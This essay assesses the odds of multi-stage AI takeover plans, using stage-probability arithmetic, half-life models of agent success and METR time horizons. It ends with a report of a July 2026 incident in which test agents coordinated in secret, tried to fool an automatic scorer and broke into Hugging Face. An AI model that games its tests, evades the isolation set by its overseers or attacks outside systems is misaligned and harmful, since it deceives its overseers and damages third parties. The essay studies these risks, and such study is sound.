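| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.2% | Below 0.001% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 39% | 15% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 91% | 83% |

The number of stages affects the overall chance of success much more when each stage could easily fail than when each is nearly certain to succeed. The six-stage race ending of *AI 2027* could have a 94% chance of working or a chance below 2%, depending on how likely each stage is to succeed.

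### When multiplying misleads

Real stages are seldom independent. Suppose four in five AI systems are very capable and complete each stage 99% of the time, while the fifth is weaker and completes each stage 54% of the time. A system picked at random has a 90% chance of completing the first stage. If it succeeds, it is probably one of the capable ones, so its chance rises to 94% at the second stage and keeps rising after that. Its chance of completing all nine stages is 73%, compared with 39% if the stages were independent and each had a 90% chance. Dependence can also lower the chance of success. For example, if every factory an AI gains brings more inspectors, success at one stage makes the next one harder.

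Some stages also allow a second attempt. One retry raises a stage's chance of success from 90% to 99%, and the nine-stage plan's from 39% to 91%, if nobody notices the first failure. If half of all first failures get the system shut down, each stage works 94.5% of the time and the whole plan about 60%. An AI whose advice a minister ignores can try again the following week, but one that fails at a coup probably couldn't try again.

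A system may have several ways to get through a stage. If it needs money, for example, it could earn it, steal it or persuade someone to donate it, and these count as one stage under the counting rule used here. If three routes each have a 50% chance of working and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is about 88%. But routes often fail for the same reason, such as the company switching the system off.

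If a plan has six stages, each with a 90% chance of success, its overall chance of success is 53%. Splitting each stage into three parts and still giving every part a 90% chance lowers the total to 15%, although nothing in the story has changed. To keep the total at 53%, each part would need a chance of about 96.5%. Few people can intuitively tell 90% from 96.5% for an event like "the defence ministry agrees to a trial".

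### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an outcome look unlikely by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities. His standard example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or roughly 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

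One surprising result doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Yudkowsky objects to the method because it invites three mistakes. People forget to update their estimates for later stages as a candidate survives the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than anyone thought at the start, so they have much better than even odds at the sixth. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they overlook routes to the same outcome that skip some of the stages.

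Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI shows how much the second mistake could matter. It divides the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six claims with probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims, which guards against the first mistake. But adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the result to 12%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

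Defenders of the method can reply that if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, their product is exactly the probability of the whole scenario, however many stages it has. People also err in the opposite direction, by overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California that caused a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The first can't be more likely, because it is one case of the second, but the detail made it easier to imagine. Takeover scenarios are full of such detail, and multiplying the probabilities of their stages is a useful way to correct for its effect.

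Both sides seem right to me, about different questions. Multiplying the stages' probabilities is a fair way to estimate the chance of one particular story, and for a story as detailed as *AI 2027* that chance should be low. The fallacy is treating the result as the chance of a takeover by any route. The method also gives a very different impression when applied to what has to go right for people. If humans stay in control only when five independent safeguards all hold, and each has an 85% chance of holding, they have a 56% chance of losing control.

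### Ord's half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of AI performance that avoids the problem of how finely to divide a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used METR's data on how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

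2^(−*t*/*T*)

Here *T* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

An agent with a half-life of 40 hours, or one working week, would complete a ten-hour task 84% of the time and a four-week task about 6% of the time. To complete a one-week task 90% of the time, it would need a half-life of between six and seven weeks. It would then complete nine such tasks in a row 39% of the time, as in the nine-stage plan. In this model, the chance of success depends only on the total length of the work, so it is the same whether the nine weeks are described as nine stages or 45 working days.

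Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that AI agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent that consistently repaired nine in ten of its mistakes would still fit the model, but its half-life would be ten times as long. The model no longer applies when mistakes delay the attempt instead of ending it. If each of nine one-month stages works 90% of the time, and a failed stage only has to be repeated, the plan is certain to succeed eventually and takes ten months on average instead of nine. For a takeover, better recovery would therefore replace some of the risk of failure with a longer duration, during which people could still discover the plan.

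*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that Ord drew on, found from a sample of failed runs that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often, while older ones tended to repeat failed actions. It also found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time, whereas Ord's formula predicts a factor of about three.

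In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which adds a second parameter, *k*. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*). A *k* of 1 gives the original model, and a lower *k* means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With the same 40-hour half-life, these values give quite different odds on long tasks:

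| Length of task | Constant failure rate | *k* = 0.6 (AI agents) | *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 400 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Under the revised model, an AI agent is about sixty times as likely to succeed at a ten-week task as under the original. It is also less reliable on short tasks, which would matter for a plan with many small steps that each have to work the first time.

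The falling failure rate has two possible explanations. Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, or the tasks may differ in difficulty, so that the long tasks agents complete are mostly the easy ones. The second effect also appeared in the example of capable and weaker systems, where the survivors looked better and better although no system improved. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations.

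Two runs of the same task will often disagree if an agent's successes are spread evenly over tasks of a given length, but will agree if it always solves some tasks and never solves others. Zhao used the agreement between repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. For five frontier models in METR's older data, the results suggested that, if anything, the rate rises. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The analysis also rests on assumptions that these data can't test, such as that a long task behaves like a shorter one that continues.

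According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the last group. If the agent succeeds at those tasks half the time, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to 58%. The rate would rise to 75% if the agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task.

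If takeover stages are like this, multiplying nine moderate probabilities is misleading. A system might almost always get through eight stages but fail the ninth however often it tried. Its chance of success would then depend on whether the plan contains a stage it can't complete and, if so, whether there is a way around that stage.

### METR's time horizons

The half-life in Ord's model is what METR calls the 50% time horizon. METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated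 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that systematic errors in the human times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

These figures measure well-specified tasks, mostly in software, with clear criteria for success. Models did worse when METR added tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

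If the trend continued, models would go from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year in about twenty months. This wouldn't show that they could succeed half the time at a one-year stage of a takeover. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critique of the measure, points out that if a task can be checked automatically, people already know how to recognise its solution. Developers can therefore train models on similar tasks. There is no automatic check for whether a cabinet minister has come to trust an adviser, and an AI can't practise on the same minister as many times as training would require.

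Time horizons can also understate an AI's ability to complete a large project. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many agents could divide them up. Similarly, much of Agent-4's three million researcher-years of work on its successor consists of experiments that can run side by side, and a failed experiment sets the project back very little. Treating all of that work as a single task would give a chance of success indistinguishable from zero, but only the part in which each step builds on the last resembles one long task.

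### Planning in an unpredictable world

Even an agent that never made a careless mistake could fail because the world changed. Boaz Barak and the computer scientist Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that an AI's gains from planning far ahead are limited, because outcomes further in the future depend more on things nobody can foresee. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule of thumb for tomorrow's weather, but neither can do much better than the seasonal average for a day three months away. Barak and Edelman expected politics and business to be similar, so a superhuman planner would have a large advantage when planning days ahead but a small one when planning years ahead.

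Suppose small errors in a forecast double every month. A planner whose information is a thousand times as precise as its rivals' can then forecast only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement would add another ten months.

Barak and Edelman concluded that AI would be strongest at short, well-defined tasks, and that people who used AI systems built for such tasks, while making the long-term decisions themselves, could compete with an AI that had long-term goals. They noted that chief executives, whose job is largely long-term strategy, are not usually the people with the highest measured intelligence. That comparison is fairly weak, since chief executives tend to be quite intelligent and rely on decades of experience, which intelligence tests don't measure.

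The best reply is that long-range forecasting has limits, but a takeover doesn't depend on it. If AI systems are far better than people at every short task, people will need AI to notice when other AI systems misbehave. An AI that is no better than a person at long-term planning could still use its superhuman short-term skills to hide its actions week after week. If misalignment is widespread, the systems that are supposed to catch misbehavior may help with it instead. Having a long-term strategy would then not protect people whose AI tools are unsafe.

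A long plan can also leave its later stages undecided at the start. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who turned Facebook from a student project into a global company over twenty years. He worked on one stage at a time, from writing the website to raising money and hiring staff. He had at most a vague idea of what would follow, and he regrouped when something failed. An AI could similarly gather money, computing power and trust, which would be useful in almost any future, and decide later how to use them.

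This reply works well for flexible plans like Agent-5's, but badly for plans that need particular people to react in a certain way on a certain date. Barak and Edelman would expect a scheme like the war U3 arranges in Clymer's story to fail, though U3 could have attacked without it. Unpredictability is also a problem for the defenders, who have to guess what a system will try next. I therefore think Barak and Edelman's argument greatly lowers the odds that an elaborate scheme would work, but lowers the odds of a takeover by less.

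### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents spent days on an unsanctioned project. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks set up a message board that other agents could find. About 1,200 of them used it over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

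The agents wanted to pass the test, a much more modest aim than a takeover. Under the counting rule, their project had three stages: finding one another, finding a general way to produce the answers, and making those answers look legitimate to the automatic scorer. They completed the first two within hours. They spent the rest of the period that METR studied on the third, and had not succeeded by 13 July. They broke into Hugging Face as part of one approach to the third stage, hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

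A model of a single agent with a half-life describes this poorly, because the project continued when individual agents ran out of time or crashed. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a successor, which assigned work to others and sent them hundreds of messages. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run.

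Seven hundred agents gave the project many retries, but they all depended on the same company's computers and were still vulnerable to failures that hit many of them at once. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended together, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified in the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. METR does not know why the runs ended together.

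METR's investigators relied heavily on AI to read transcripts that were too long for people, and they caught it making mistakes. They also looked only at activity up to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its systems after that. METR's findings fit the reply to Barak and Edelman better than the picture of a master planner. The attack grew out of the agents' earlier attempts to cheat, and hundreds of them switched to it within hours of an opportunity, so none of them had to foresee it when the board began.

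The agents also misjudged how many stages they needed. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check. The answers they had on the first night would have passed, but they spent the next four days trying to complete a stage their plan did not require, and broke into another company in the attempt.
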